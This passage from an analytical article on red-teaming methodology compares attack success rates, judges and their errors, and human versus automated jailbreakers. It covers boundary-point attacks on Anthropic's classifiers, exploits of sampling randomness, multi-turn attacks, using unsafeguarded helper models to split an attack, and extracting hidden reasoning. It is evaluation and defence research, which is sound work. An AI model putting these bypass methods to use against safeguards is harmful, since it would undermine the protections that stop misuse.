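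Perhaps most usefully, they could see the classifier's scores. An outsider sees only that two messages were blocked, but a tester who sees that one scored 0.99 and the other 0.80 knows to build on the one that came closer to getting through.

With this access, the institutes found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the vulnerability. Neither Anthropic nor the institutes reported what the same testers would have found without the access, so how much it helped them is unknown.

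Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of one kind of access, seeing the target's private reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, this access raised the attack success rate after 150 attempts from 27% to 39% against a copy of itself and from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon. Against two weaker targets, the gain was only two percentage points, which could be chance.

### Is a tester with inside access too strong?

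Real attackers don't get a developer's documents and classifier scores, so a test with this access may make a system look weaker than it is. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) makes this point about AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards. AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. OpenAI wrote that some of the failures would be much harder for malicious users to find. By the end of testing, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing.

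The usual reply is that attackers eventually learn how a defence works, because employees leave, documents leak, researchers publish, and a patient outsider can infer a lot from what gets through. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the design, so Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human red-teamers about every defence in the system. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise proposes that when a defence polices an agent's actions from outside the model, the test attacker should know the policy it enforces.

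UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* later showed that an attacker can do without the scores. Its automated attacker learned only whether each message had been blocked, but still found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers and for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Against Anthropic's classifiers, it used about 660,000 queries, which cost $330. On a set of harmful questions, the answers it obtained rose from 0% of the available marks to 25.5% on average, and to 68% with some basic prompting.

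The figure of a few hundred dollars excludes most of the effort. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. On OpenAI's system, AISI again used accounts exempt from bans.

The reply doesn't work for that exemption. Once an attacker learns a filter's design, its secrecy no longer offers any protection, but a company can still ban attackers who know about its bans. Giving testers inside information therefore fairly represents what a filter will eventually face, while switching off bans measures only the filter and underestimates the protection the whole product provides.

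How long a defence lasts also depends on whether successful attackers share what they find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares two models released six months apart, both of which his team at AISI broke. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, while the older one took about ten minutes because the team used a public attack it already knew.

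## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Davies's team needed far longer to break one model than the other, partly because the models differ and partly because the team already knew an attack that worked on one of them. Attack success rates (ASRs) can also differ for reasons other than the models themselves. If one chatbot has an ASR of 20% and another 40%, the lower rate is good evidence of a safer chatbot only if the two tests were alike in everything else that affects the rate.

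Chouldechova and colleagues set out when such a comparison works. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success, which a tester defines by making four choices:

- Success criterion: which replies would count as successes if the judge never made a mistake.
- Objectives: the whole range of harmful requests that the test's objectives should represent.
- Conditions: what the attacker knows, may do and can spend.
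- Aggregation: how the results of separate attempts combine into one verdict on each objective.

Comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) can show which target is safer, or which attack is stronger, if two conditions hold. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must accurately estimate its own probability (measurement validity). However many patients it enrolled, a clinical trial would fail the first condition if it compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, and the second if it recorded some dead patients as survivors.

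Running the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains a new model on the questions in a public test, the new model's score no longer measures the same thing as the old model's. A fair comparison also doesn't always require the same procedure. To compare how often a chatbot produces toxic speech in English and in French, a tester needs different prompts but the same definition of toxic speech.

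### Attempts and how testers combine them

In one of the paper's examples, the inventors of an attack called Generation Exploitation reported that it had an ASR of 89% on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for the search algorithm of Zou and colleagues. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. Its inventors collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per objective, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. They collected only one reply per objective for the search algorithm. An objective with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the two ASRs estimate very different probabilities.

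Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the settings themselves mattered by collecting 49 replies at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of objectives achieved at least once rose with randomness, because the successes were spread across more objectives.

They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a very random setting, and achieved 83% of the objectives. In a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges differed, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The 83% may be somewhat too high, because very random settings can produce garbled text, and the same judge had earlier counted some replies without words as successes. Still, anyone who tests a new jailbreak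 with 50 attempts should show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

The same label can refer to different calculations. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of objectives on which at least one prompt works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best prompt. Suppose a tester has five prompts for the shop's chatbot, and each works on a different one of the five objectives. The "Top-1" rate is then 100% by the first definition and 20% by the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish. Readers can rarely convert one rate into another, because doing so requires a log of every attempt.

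### Objectives that aren't equally harmful

The 160 requests came from a test set whose creators meant each one to violate a company's usage policy. When the creators sent the requests unaltered, models complied with between 31% and 52%. Those rates are less alarming than they sound, because the requests include questions like how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They found one request where complying would clearly have broken the policy and two where it clearly would not have. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it. The creators had reported an ASR above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban, but the policy may have allowed many of those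 answers.

Harmless requests also hide differences between models. Suppose 30% of a test's requests are harmless and every model answers them. If one model complies with 10% of the harmful requests and another with 2%, their ASRs will be 37% and 31%, and a fivefold difference in compliance will look minor.

Comparing ASRs for different kinds of harm is harder still. A model may do worse on questions about crime than on questions about hate speech only because the two sets differ in difficulty. If both sets are samples of what users really ask, the comparison shows which kind of harmful request the model grants more often in practice, though not which kind a determined attacker would find easier.

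### What counts as success

Studies also set very different thresholds for success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges, labels a reply harmful if it partly complies, even if it is heavily caveated and its instructions would fail in practice. Hagendorff and colleagues counted only replies detailed enough for a layperson to follow. A model that often gives vague, hedged answers would look much safer by the second standard than by the first.

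*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on the newer version of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, counts a jailbreak as successful on a question if the answer scores at least half as high as the same model's answer without safeguards. This relative threshold is a sensible way to measure how much the safeguards remove, but it is less suitable for comparing models, because an answer with half a weak model's score may contain much less dangerous information than one with half a strong model's score.

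### Changing only the judge

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) isolated the judge's effect in *When Scanners Lie* by changing only the judge. They ran Garak, an open-source program that tests language models with collections of attacks, against three models and saved about 23,000 replies from 25 categories of attack. They scored the same replies with Garak's own judges, most of which look for preset words or patterns, and with a language model, Grok-4.1.

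In 22 of the 25 categories, the two kinds of judge disagreed on more than 5% of replies. In six they disagreed on more than half, and in one on 97%. Disagreement doesn't always change the ASR, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. But Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge could move a category's ASR by up to 33 percentage points either way.

Another language model, GPT-5.2, then checked the replies in the 22 unstable categories. It agreed with Grok on 89% of them and with Garak's judges on 72%. Garak's judges still did better than Grok in four categories, and a majority vote of three language models did slightly worse than Grok alone. GPT-5.2 may make some of the same mistakes as Grok, which would make Grok look more accurate than it is, but it agreed with a human annotator, the paper's lead author, on 93% of a sample of 200 replies.

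Changing the judge can reverse how two models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model judging the same attack gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A judge's mistakes raise the ASR of some attacks more than others. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people read 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, from five kinds of attack on four open models, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). On one small model, Best-of-N, the method of random changes that Hughes and colleagues used, had the highest ASR. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful. An attack that sends thousands of variations is more likely to get a harmless reply flagged by mistake.

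Nobody read the unflagged replies, so this correction removes false alarms but can't add the successes the judge missed. The paper's conclusion that judges do little better than chance may not hold for all replies, because the researchers tested other judges only on replies that one judge had already flagged. That leaves out the plain refusals, which are the easiest to judge correctly.

Using several judges helps only a limited amount, because they can all make the same mistake. On some objectives in the study, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

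### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A tester who knows how often the judge errs can correct the measured attack success rate. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real successes it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of real failures it leaves unflagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates both from a sample of replies that people have also labelled.

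The replies a judge flags are a mixture of successes it recognises and failures it mistakes for successes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 10% of the replies from chatbot A and 6% of those from chatbot B. The corrected rates are 5.9% and 1.2%, so a 1.7-fold difference becomes fivefold. Counting 1,000 replies from each chatbot shows why:

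| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 59 | 12 |
| Real successes that the judge flags | 53 | 11 |
| Failures that the judge flags by mistake | 47 | 49 |
| All flagged replies | 100 | 60 |

The judge wrongly flags nearly 50 replies from each chatbot, which is almost half of A's flagged replies but about four-fifths of B's. With this judge, the observed attack success rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. Well-defended models therefore look more vulnerable than they are, and the differences between them look smaller.

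The correction depends on how accurately the judge's errors are estimated. If people label 200 failed attacks and the judge gets 190 of them right, its estimated specificity is 95%, plus or minus about three points. If the specificity is really 97%, the corrected rates are 8.0% for chatbot A and 3.4% for chatbot B, a 2.3-fold difference. If it is 94%, the corrected rate for B is zero. The gap between the two rates varies much less, from 4.6 to 4.8 percentage points across this range, so a tester can be fairly confident that A is easier to break without knowing how many times easier.

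The formula gives an impossible, negative rate if the observed rate is below the judge's rate of false alarms (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). An observed rate of 4% would become −1.2% here. An observed rate of zero is a different problem, which arose in *Catching One in Five* (2026) with AI agents that carry out transactions for customers. If the judge flags nothing, the formula has no successes to scale up, so only people reading the records can find out whether the judge missed any.

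*Catching One in Five* also warns against measuring the judge's errors in one unit and the ASR in another. A specificity of 95% per reply can't be used directly in the formula for ASR per objective, because false alarms build up over repeated attempts.

The calculation for chatbots A and B assumed that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. If it doesn't, the comparison can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens, for instance, if the judge flags as successes 76% of the true successes and 16% of the failures on one system, but 90% and 30% on the other.

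*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when testers apply one set of error rates to two models anyway. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J. J ranges from 0 for a judge that guesses to 1 for a perfect judge, so a mismatch in the error rates distorts the result more when the judge is poor. In tests with biology exam questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. One comparison with shared error rates ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence.

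These were exam answers, but attacks probably make the problem worse, since they can change how a target writes as well as what it writes. The safest remedy is to have people label a sample of replies for each combination of target and attack. That is expensive, and Fiedler notes that it removes much of the saving from shared error rates.

### Comparing people with machines

Comparing human red-teamers with automated attackers raises most of these problems at once, even when an automatic check makes the judge fairly reliable. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people attacked an AI agent based on GPT-5 Mini and defended by Spotlighting, and between 0.4% and 0.9% of their submissions succeeded, depending on how much the model reasoned. Against the same model and defence, the automated search succeeded in 47% of scenarios. Although the automated rate is at least fifty times higher,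 the two can't be compared directly, because one is per submission and the other is per scenario.

But the 47% is a rate per scenario, and each scenario allowed up to 800 queries. Successful searches typically took about 74 queries and failed ones used all 800, so the automated attack succeeded roughly once per thousand queries. By that measure, people did several times better.

That comparison isn't fair either. The contest used only one scenario for this defence, while the search covered 80. Contestants could also succeed repeatedly with similar texts. Their submissions counted as successes only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while for the search, the attacker's task alone was enough.

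The contest's rates per submission are also odd because a larger share of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Spotlighting defence (43.7%) than with no defence (28.8%). The defence is unlikely to have made the agent so much easier to attack. The prize for the shortest text may explain the difference, if people submitted more trimmed versions of working attacks in the defended challenge.

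Nasr and colleagues give two general reasons why it is difficult to compare people with machines. First, contestants range from experts to people with almost no skill, and most attempts may come from inexperienced people or from people who submit the same thing repeatedly, perhaps with a script. An average over all submissions can therefore understate how well skilled people attack. Second, a program can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to write a few, so needing more attempts doesn't make it a worse attacker.

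Some studies compare automated attacks with human ones without testing any humans themselves. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) compares an automated method with manual red-teaming, but its figures for manual red-teaming are typical results from the security literature, measured on other systems. Such a comparison can't show which would do better against the same target.

### Choosing a common unit

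No unit is fair for every purpose, because each answers a different question.

| Unit | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt | What share of the attacks in a company's logs should it expect to work? |
| Objectives achieved within a number of attempts | How much can an attacker achieve before the company closes the account? |
| Objectives achieved within a number of hours | How long does the system hold out against someone who keeps working? |
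| Objectives achieved within a budget in dollars | Would an attacker with this much money do better to hire people or run a program? |
| Result of the best attacker | Can anyone in this group break the system? |
| Result of the average attacker | What would a typical member of this group achieve? |

Attempts are the natural unit when the target limits them, for instance by locking out suspicious accounts. When attackers run an open model on their own computers, no one limits their attempts, so time or money is the better unit.

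Hours are a better measure of effort for people than for machines. Doubling the number of computers may halve the time a search takes at about the same cost, so a machine's running time is a poor guide to how hard the target is. Human hours are also difficult to measure. The red-teamers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported their own development time, so comparing their hours with a machine's running time means comparing recalled times with logged ones. The study counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, to exclude people who were using their access for something else.

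Money can measure both labour and computing, so it is the most promising unit for comparing people with machines. Security researchers already use it for penetration testing, in which people or AI agents break into a computer network with its owner's permission. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that two versions of an agent called ARTEMIS found similar numbers of vulnerabilities, but one cost $18 an hour and the other $59. It compares these costs with the average salary of a human tester, $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour.

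*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) instead prices a junior tester at $150 an hour, the rate a client might pay. This makes human testers two and a half times as expensive as they would be if priced by salary. In that study, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $3.63 per confirmed finding with a purpose-built set of tools and $8.26 without it. The paper estimates that a person would cost 10 to 21 times as much as the agent for equivalent coverage. It calls the comparison illustrative because no person did the work and it assumed a tester would need 8 to 16 hours.

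Prices also depend on whether they include the cost of developing the attack. Someone who already has the program for UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers would pay only the small query cost, while someone starting from nothing would also have to pay for months of work.

Whatever the unit, the tester has to decide whose results to count. ARTEMIS came second in its contest and beat 90% of the human participants, according to Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. If only one person did better, the group had about ten people, so a few stronger or weaker testers would have changed the rank considerably. A rank shows how an attacker compares with a particular group, but not how many objectives it achieved.

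A group's best result also improves as the group grows. If each person has only a 1% chance of breaking a system, independently of the others, at least one of 500 people will break it 99% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reported the crowd's combined result, which is the right human figure for a company whose attackers share what they find, because one attacker's success then helps them all. A fair machine figure would come from many independent runs with the same total budget as the crowd. For a company worried about a single hostile customer, the average contestant is a better guide than the crowd, if the customer is about as skilled and persistent as that contestant.

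## Do automated attackers break what human red-teamers break?

Suppose the shop hires a red-teamer to attack its chatbot and also runs an attack program with the same five objectives. The red-teamer gets the discount code, the supplier's name and a promise of a refund. The program gets the supplier's name and the refund promise, and also makes the chatbot recommend a rival shop and insult a customer. The program has the higher attack success rate (ASR), 80% of objectives compared with 60%, but a shopkeeper who ran only the program would believe that the discount code was safe.

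To know whether a program can replace people, a tester therefore needs its coverage as well as its ASR. Coverage is the share of the objectives achieved by people that the program also achieves, which here is two out of three. Most studies report only the ASRs for people and for the program, often from tests that differ in more than the type of attacker. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues is an exception. Contestants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios used for the comparison, so the search attack's success rate of 69% was also its coverage. The search attack failed in the other nine scenarios.

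### People over several turns, programs in one

In 2024, human red-teamers seemed clearly better than automated attackers at breaking models. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had human red-teamers attack models protected by several recent defences, using objectives from HarmBench. Reported ASRs against these defences were below 10% for automated attacks that sent a single message, but above 70% for the red-teamers, who could hold a conversation. The red-teamers also recovered hazardous biology knowledge from models that had been trained to forget it. The published collection contains 537 successful jailbreaks and 2,912 messages, or between five and six messages per jailbreak on average.

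This comparison changes both the type of attacker, from programs to people, and the number of turns, from one to several. A defence that has learned to refuse single harmful messages might fail against any attacker who builds up to the request gradually. To separate the two effects, a tester would also need people restricted to one message and programs that can hold a conversation.

Later researchers did let programs converse with their targets, and the reasoning models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested succeeded far more often in conversation than plain requests had. In 2025, a reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues, which revised its attempts much as a person would, completely broke Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Li's red-teamers had broken. The low automated ASRs of 2024 were therefore probably due to weak attacks rather than to a human ability that programs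 can't match.

### Automation that people chose for themselves

Crucible, run by the security company Dreadnode, is a website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, a language model guards a secret piece of text, so a simple rule can decide whether an attack worked. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges. Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%, where a case is a user's work on a challenge and may include many attempts.

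Users chose their own approach, though, and only 5.2% of them (about 87 people) used automation. Someone who writes a program to attack a chatbot is probably more skilled and determined than someone who types a few messages and gives up, and might well have done better by hand too.

This kind of selection could account for the whole difference. Suppose skilled users solve 70% of the challenges they take on and everyone else solves 40%, whether or not they automate. If skilled users account for all the automated cases and a quarter of the manual ones, the success rates will be 70% for automated cases and 47.5% for manual ones, almost exactly the published figures.

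Users could also choose the approach to suit the challenge, or start by hand and write a program only after finding something promising. In the second case, the attack would be counted as automated even though a person found the idea by hand. A fairer experiment would randomly assign an approach to each participant, all of whom could program.

When people working by hand succeeded, they were often about five times faster than automated programs, particularly on challenges that called for creative reasoning. Perhaps they mostly solved the challenges that need one good idea, while programs also solved some that require trying many variations.

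### Human testing of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has had people attack its safeguard classifiers since 2024, so the results show how human red-teamers fare as one kind of defence improves. In the first exercise, Anthropic gave invited red-teamers ten forbidden questions and counted a universal jailbreak as successful only if the model answered all ten in detail. Only 183 of the 405 invited took an active part. They spent 3,000 hours in total, about 16 each, and none succeeded.

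The public challenge in February 2025 had a different outcome. According to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, the bug-bounty company that ran the challenge with Anthropic, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot. Four teams passed all eight levels and earned a total of $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. People therefore broke the system four times if passing every level is enough, but only once if it takes a fully universal jailbreak.

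Anthropic continued to pay human attackers, and its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated safety system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By then, expert testers were also automating part of their work. The American and British government institutes that tested the classifiers built a system that refined attacks automatically and, as Anthropic reported in 2025, used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

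By January 2026, human red-teamers were finding very few attacks that worked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Anthropic found that one improvement, a classifier that checks each reply together with its request, by itself cut human red-teamers' successful attempts by more than half.

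These results are encouraging for the defence, but successes this rare make human testing less useful for measuring it. The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours. If such discoveries happen at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one per 67,000 hours to one per 300 hours. If Anthropic made the classifiers three times as hard to break and repeated the exercise, the red-teamers might find one vulnerability again, or none, and neither result would show whether the change had worked. To compare two strong defences, a developer needs an attacker that succeeds often enough for the difference to show.

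In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute showed that an automated attacker could get through classifiers that had withstood nearly all of this human effort.

### How Anvil works

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety roadmap, reports that on October 6, 2026, the company met its goal of matching the combined red-teaming of all its bounty participants. In November, Anthropic published details of the system, called Anvil. The Chinese technology news site 智东西 summarised them in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

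Anvil runs many independent sessions in parallel. In each one, a Claude model sends requests to the target, reads the replies and decides what to try next. Researchers can give it opening strategies, but Claude plans the attack over many turns using its own reasoning, with no fixed search procedure. Anthropic wanted such a system because attackers can spend weeks or months on a released model, while a developer has only hours or days to test it before release.

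Anthropic compared Anvil with people in three areas:

| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: most severe jailbreak, in 24 pairs of question and classifier | Ahead in 0 | Ahead in 23, tied in 1 |
| Cybersecurity: pairs of task and model broken | 2 of the 22 they tried (11 by their own count) | 24 of 24 |
| Hidden reasoning: requests sent before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 |

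Anvil won all three comparisons, but each has a different unit and different weaknesses.

### Eight questions about biology

The biology test used eight questions from the bounties that Anthropic ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. For each question and each of three generations of classifier, Anthropic compared Anvil's most severe jailbreak with the most severe one people had submitted. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

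The 24 pairs cover only eight questions, and an attack that gets an answer from one classifier may well get it from the next, so the pairs aren't independent tests. Even so, 23 wins and no losses is hard to explain by luck. If Anvil and the people had been equally likely to lead on each question, the chance of Anvil leading on all eight would be 1 in 256.

A bigger problem is that the comparison uses each side's best result, which improves with the number of attempts. If every attempt by Anvil or the bounty hunters were equally likely to be the most severe, Anvil would have the best result with probability m/(m + n), where m is its number of attempts and n is theirs. With 23 times as many attempts, it would win about 23 of 24 pairs on average without being any better at attacking. However, 智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average at the same number of requests,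 so the number of attempts doesn't fully explain its wins.

The bounty hunters may also not have been a very strong opponent, because they may not have put in much effort. In one bounty on the biology classifiers, they worked only 430 hours in total over more than seven weeks, which is about one and a half full-time jobs shared among all the participants. Anthropic's earlier exercises had involved several times as many hours. The bounty hunters found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

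Incentives could also have made people do worse. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* asks for universal jailbreaks, so a participant who wants the reward should look for one method that works across many questions, even if it gets less detailed answers. Comparing results on single questions would then penalise people for doing what Anthropic had asked.

Anthropic separately compared the two best universal jailbreak candidates from the latest bounty with three that Anvil had found. Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case. This comparison removes the objection about incentives, but five jailbreaks are a small sample.

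Anthropic also did the judging. It decided that the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty findings, though it had acknowledged when presenting its draft severity scale that nobody agrees on how to describe a jailbreak's severity. That disagreement affects the 23 wins less than the averages, because experts can agree on which of two answers is more dangerous without agreeing on how much worse a severe answer is than a moderate one. Outside experts could check the wins by reading both answers without knowing who had obtained them.

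### Nine breaks that didn't count

In the cybersecurity tests, the target model had to carry out attacks rather than explain them. In the 41 tasks of the ExploitBench V8 benchmark, a model has to use an old flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine to run code of its choosing. In another benchmark, ExploitGym, the model attacks old flaws in open-source software and proves success by reading a protected marker. These tasks are easier to judge than biology answers because an attack either works or doesn't.

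Anvil got a protected version of Anthropic's Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks. The hardest benchmark, ExploitBench, took about 2,800 messages per task on average. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase was about 28-fold.

Anthropic then invited outside experts to attack four protected models on six tasks from a set called Cybertasks, for a total of 24 task-model pairs. The experts tried 22 pairs and reported breaking 11. Anthropic checked their records and found that in nine of the 11, they had used a helper model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic's definition of a break requires the protected model to carry out every step itself, so only two of the 11 counted. Anvil broke all 24 pairs under that definition, taking 0.5 to 3.5 hours on each.

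Whether the nine should count depends on what the test is for. If a customer gets half of the discount code from the shop's chatbot and the other half from a careless cashier, the customer still gets the discount. But the chatbot does not count as broken under a rule like Anthropic's, because it never gave away the whole code.

Anthropic's rule makes sense for measuring the safeguards on one model. When a helper model does all the dangerous work, the target may have contributed nothing the attacker couldn't have got elsewhere, and no safeguard on the target could have prevented the attack. But the rule is too strict for estimating what real attackers could achieve, because they don't care which model writes which piece of code and can run open models without safeguards on their own computers.

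Testers could settle most of the nine cases by giving the helper model the same task without the target. The break should count only if the helper fails alone and succeeds with the target, because then the target supplied something the attacker needed.

The strict rule probably also makes the experts look less skilled than they are. Once they had completed a task with a helper model, they had little reason to spend more hours repeating it without one. They might have broken some of the nine pairs under the stricter rule if they had kept going, so two is a lower limit on the number they could have broken.

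Anvil succeeded on every pair under either rule, while the experts succeeded on half of the pairs they tried, even with all 11 breaks counted. The rule matters more for estimating how much effort an attack takes. Anvil's message counts apply to an attacker who makes the protected target do every step. A real attacker could send the target only the steps that a helper model can't manage, and might need far fewer messages.

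In one cyber test, two teams of outside experts spent more than 225 hours and made over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, two of Anthropic's newer models. The comparison with Anvil used separate tasks, so it doesn't show whether Anvil would have found one.

### Leaks of hidden reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide it from users, partly to prevent distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert distillation campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. In the third comparison, attackers tried to make protected models reveal their hidden reasoning on problems in mathematics, science and programming. An attack succeeded if the leaked text passed a set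 threshold for completeness.

Anvil's first substantial leak came after 435 requests, and the experts' first came after about 102,200, or 235 times as many. This ratio is based on just one success on each side. If each side had a constant chance of success per request, Anvil's chance could be anywhere from about 6 to about 9,000 times the experts' (at 95% confidence). Anvil was almost certainly more efficient per request, but the figure of 235 is too uncertain to rely on.

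智东西 also gives a more reliable comparison. The experts needed about 102,200 requests to get their first leak. After the same number, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of the 76 tasks. Those successes weren't independent, since a strategy that works on one mathematics problem may work on many others. But real attackers can reuse strategies too, and anyone collecting reasoning to train a model needs a great deal of it.

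The experts must have used programs to send most of their requests, because they took more than 27 hours to reach their first leak, and 102,200 requests in 27 hours is about one per second. The comparison is between an AI agent and people with scripts, and counting requests puts the people at a disadvantage. A script can send thousands of slightly different requests for little money, so its author has no reason to limit the number. Each of Anvil's requests also involved reasoning by a capable model, which costs money. A comparison in dollars might give a much smaller ratio.

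In total, the experts sent about 2.04 million requests and Anvil about 132,000, spread over some 649 sessions. The worst leaks the experts eventually found were about as severe as Anvil's worst, so Anvil's advantage here was in speed and the number of tasks.

Anthropic also used Anvil to compare defences that had become too strong for human testers to compare. It measured how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. Between an early version of the classifier and the current one, this number rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1. Human testers needed 100,000 requests for a single success, so measuring a threefold improvement with them would have taken an enormous test.

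To save time, Anthropic compiled 79 sessions that each pair a task with a strategy already known to work. Starting from these sessions cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours without changing how the classifier versions ranked. The weakness, as with other tests based on known attacks, is that developers could train a classifier on the same strategies.

### How much of the advantage comes from the model?

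Anthropic found that Anvil usually got past a larger share of targets' safeguards when it ran on a stronger Claude model. Panfilov and colleagues had found the same relationship among much weaker attackers. This relationship suggests that automated attackers will improve with each new model even if nobody redesigns them, while the people in a bounty programme stay about as skilled as they were.

The tools around the model also affect attack success. With a similar attack budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 tasks from the Cybertasks set (95%), compared with 75 (60%) for Anthropic's best earlier system. The older system could take back part of a conversation and try again, but it lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores and exploring complicated strategies. If both systems ran on the same Claude model, the missing tools account for most of the difference.

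Anvil's tool for probing scores also complicates the comparison with people. If the bounty hunters couldn't see the scores, Anvil won partly because it had better access. UK AISI's automated attack worked without scores but needed hundreds of thousands of queries. A fairer test would either give people the scores or take them away from Anvil.

Real attackers would have trouble running Anvil as Anthropic does, because Anthropic can switch off the safeguards on the attacking model. When Anthropic left the safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of sessions, and 85% of those blocks came at the first request. An outsider using Claude as the attacker would therefore have to jailbreak it first, as Kritz and colleagues did with their attacking models.

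Such an attack is still possible when 97% of sessions are blocked. If the remaining 3% work normally and the attacker can retry freely, they need about 33 starts for each useful session. That is only a nuisance for someone with a script and plenty of accounts, though Anthropic may close the accounts long before they make that many starts. The attacker could also use an open model without safeguards, but the attack should succeed less often if that model is less capable than the best Claude.

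### What has reversed since 2024

Automated attackers have overtaken people at jailbreaking well-defended chatbots. In 2024, people got past defences that stopped the usual automated attacks. In 2026, an automated attacker beat people on the same objectives, against defences much stronger than those of 2024. It did better at getting answers to dangerous biology questions, making a protected model carry out cyberattacks and extracting hidden reasoning.

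In these tasks, as in Crucible's challenges, the tester fixes the objective in advance, can score each result quickly, and lets the attacker try thousands of times. Those conditions favor automated attackers, which can keep trying indefinitely. Automated attackers may have less of an advantage where someone first has to work out what is worth attacking, or where only an expert with a laboratory could tell whether an answer is right. They would also lose much of their advantage against a service that closes suspicious accounts, since few real attackers could send the thousands of messages that Anvil needed for a hard task from one account without being noticed.

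The evidence on prompt injection is mixed. Nasr and colleagues' search attack did worse than the human crowd, but GPT-Red did better than the human contestants on scenarios from another contest. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red specifically to attack, while the search used a general-purpose model. So automated attackers may now beat humans at prompt injection too, but only if they are specially trained.

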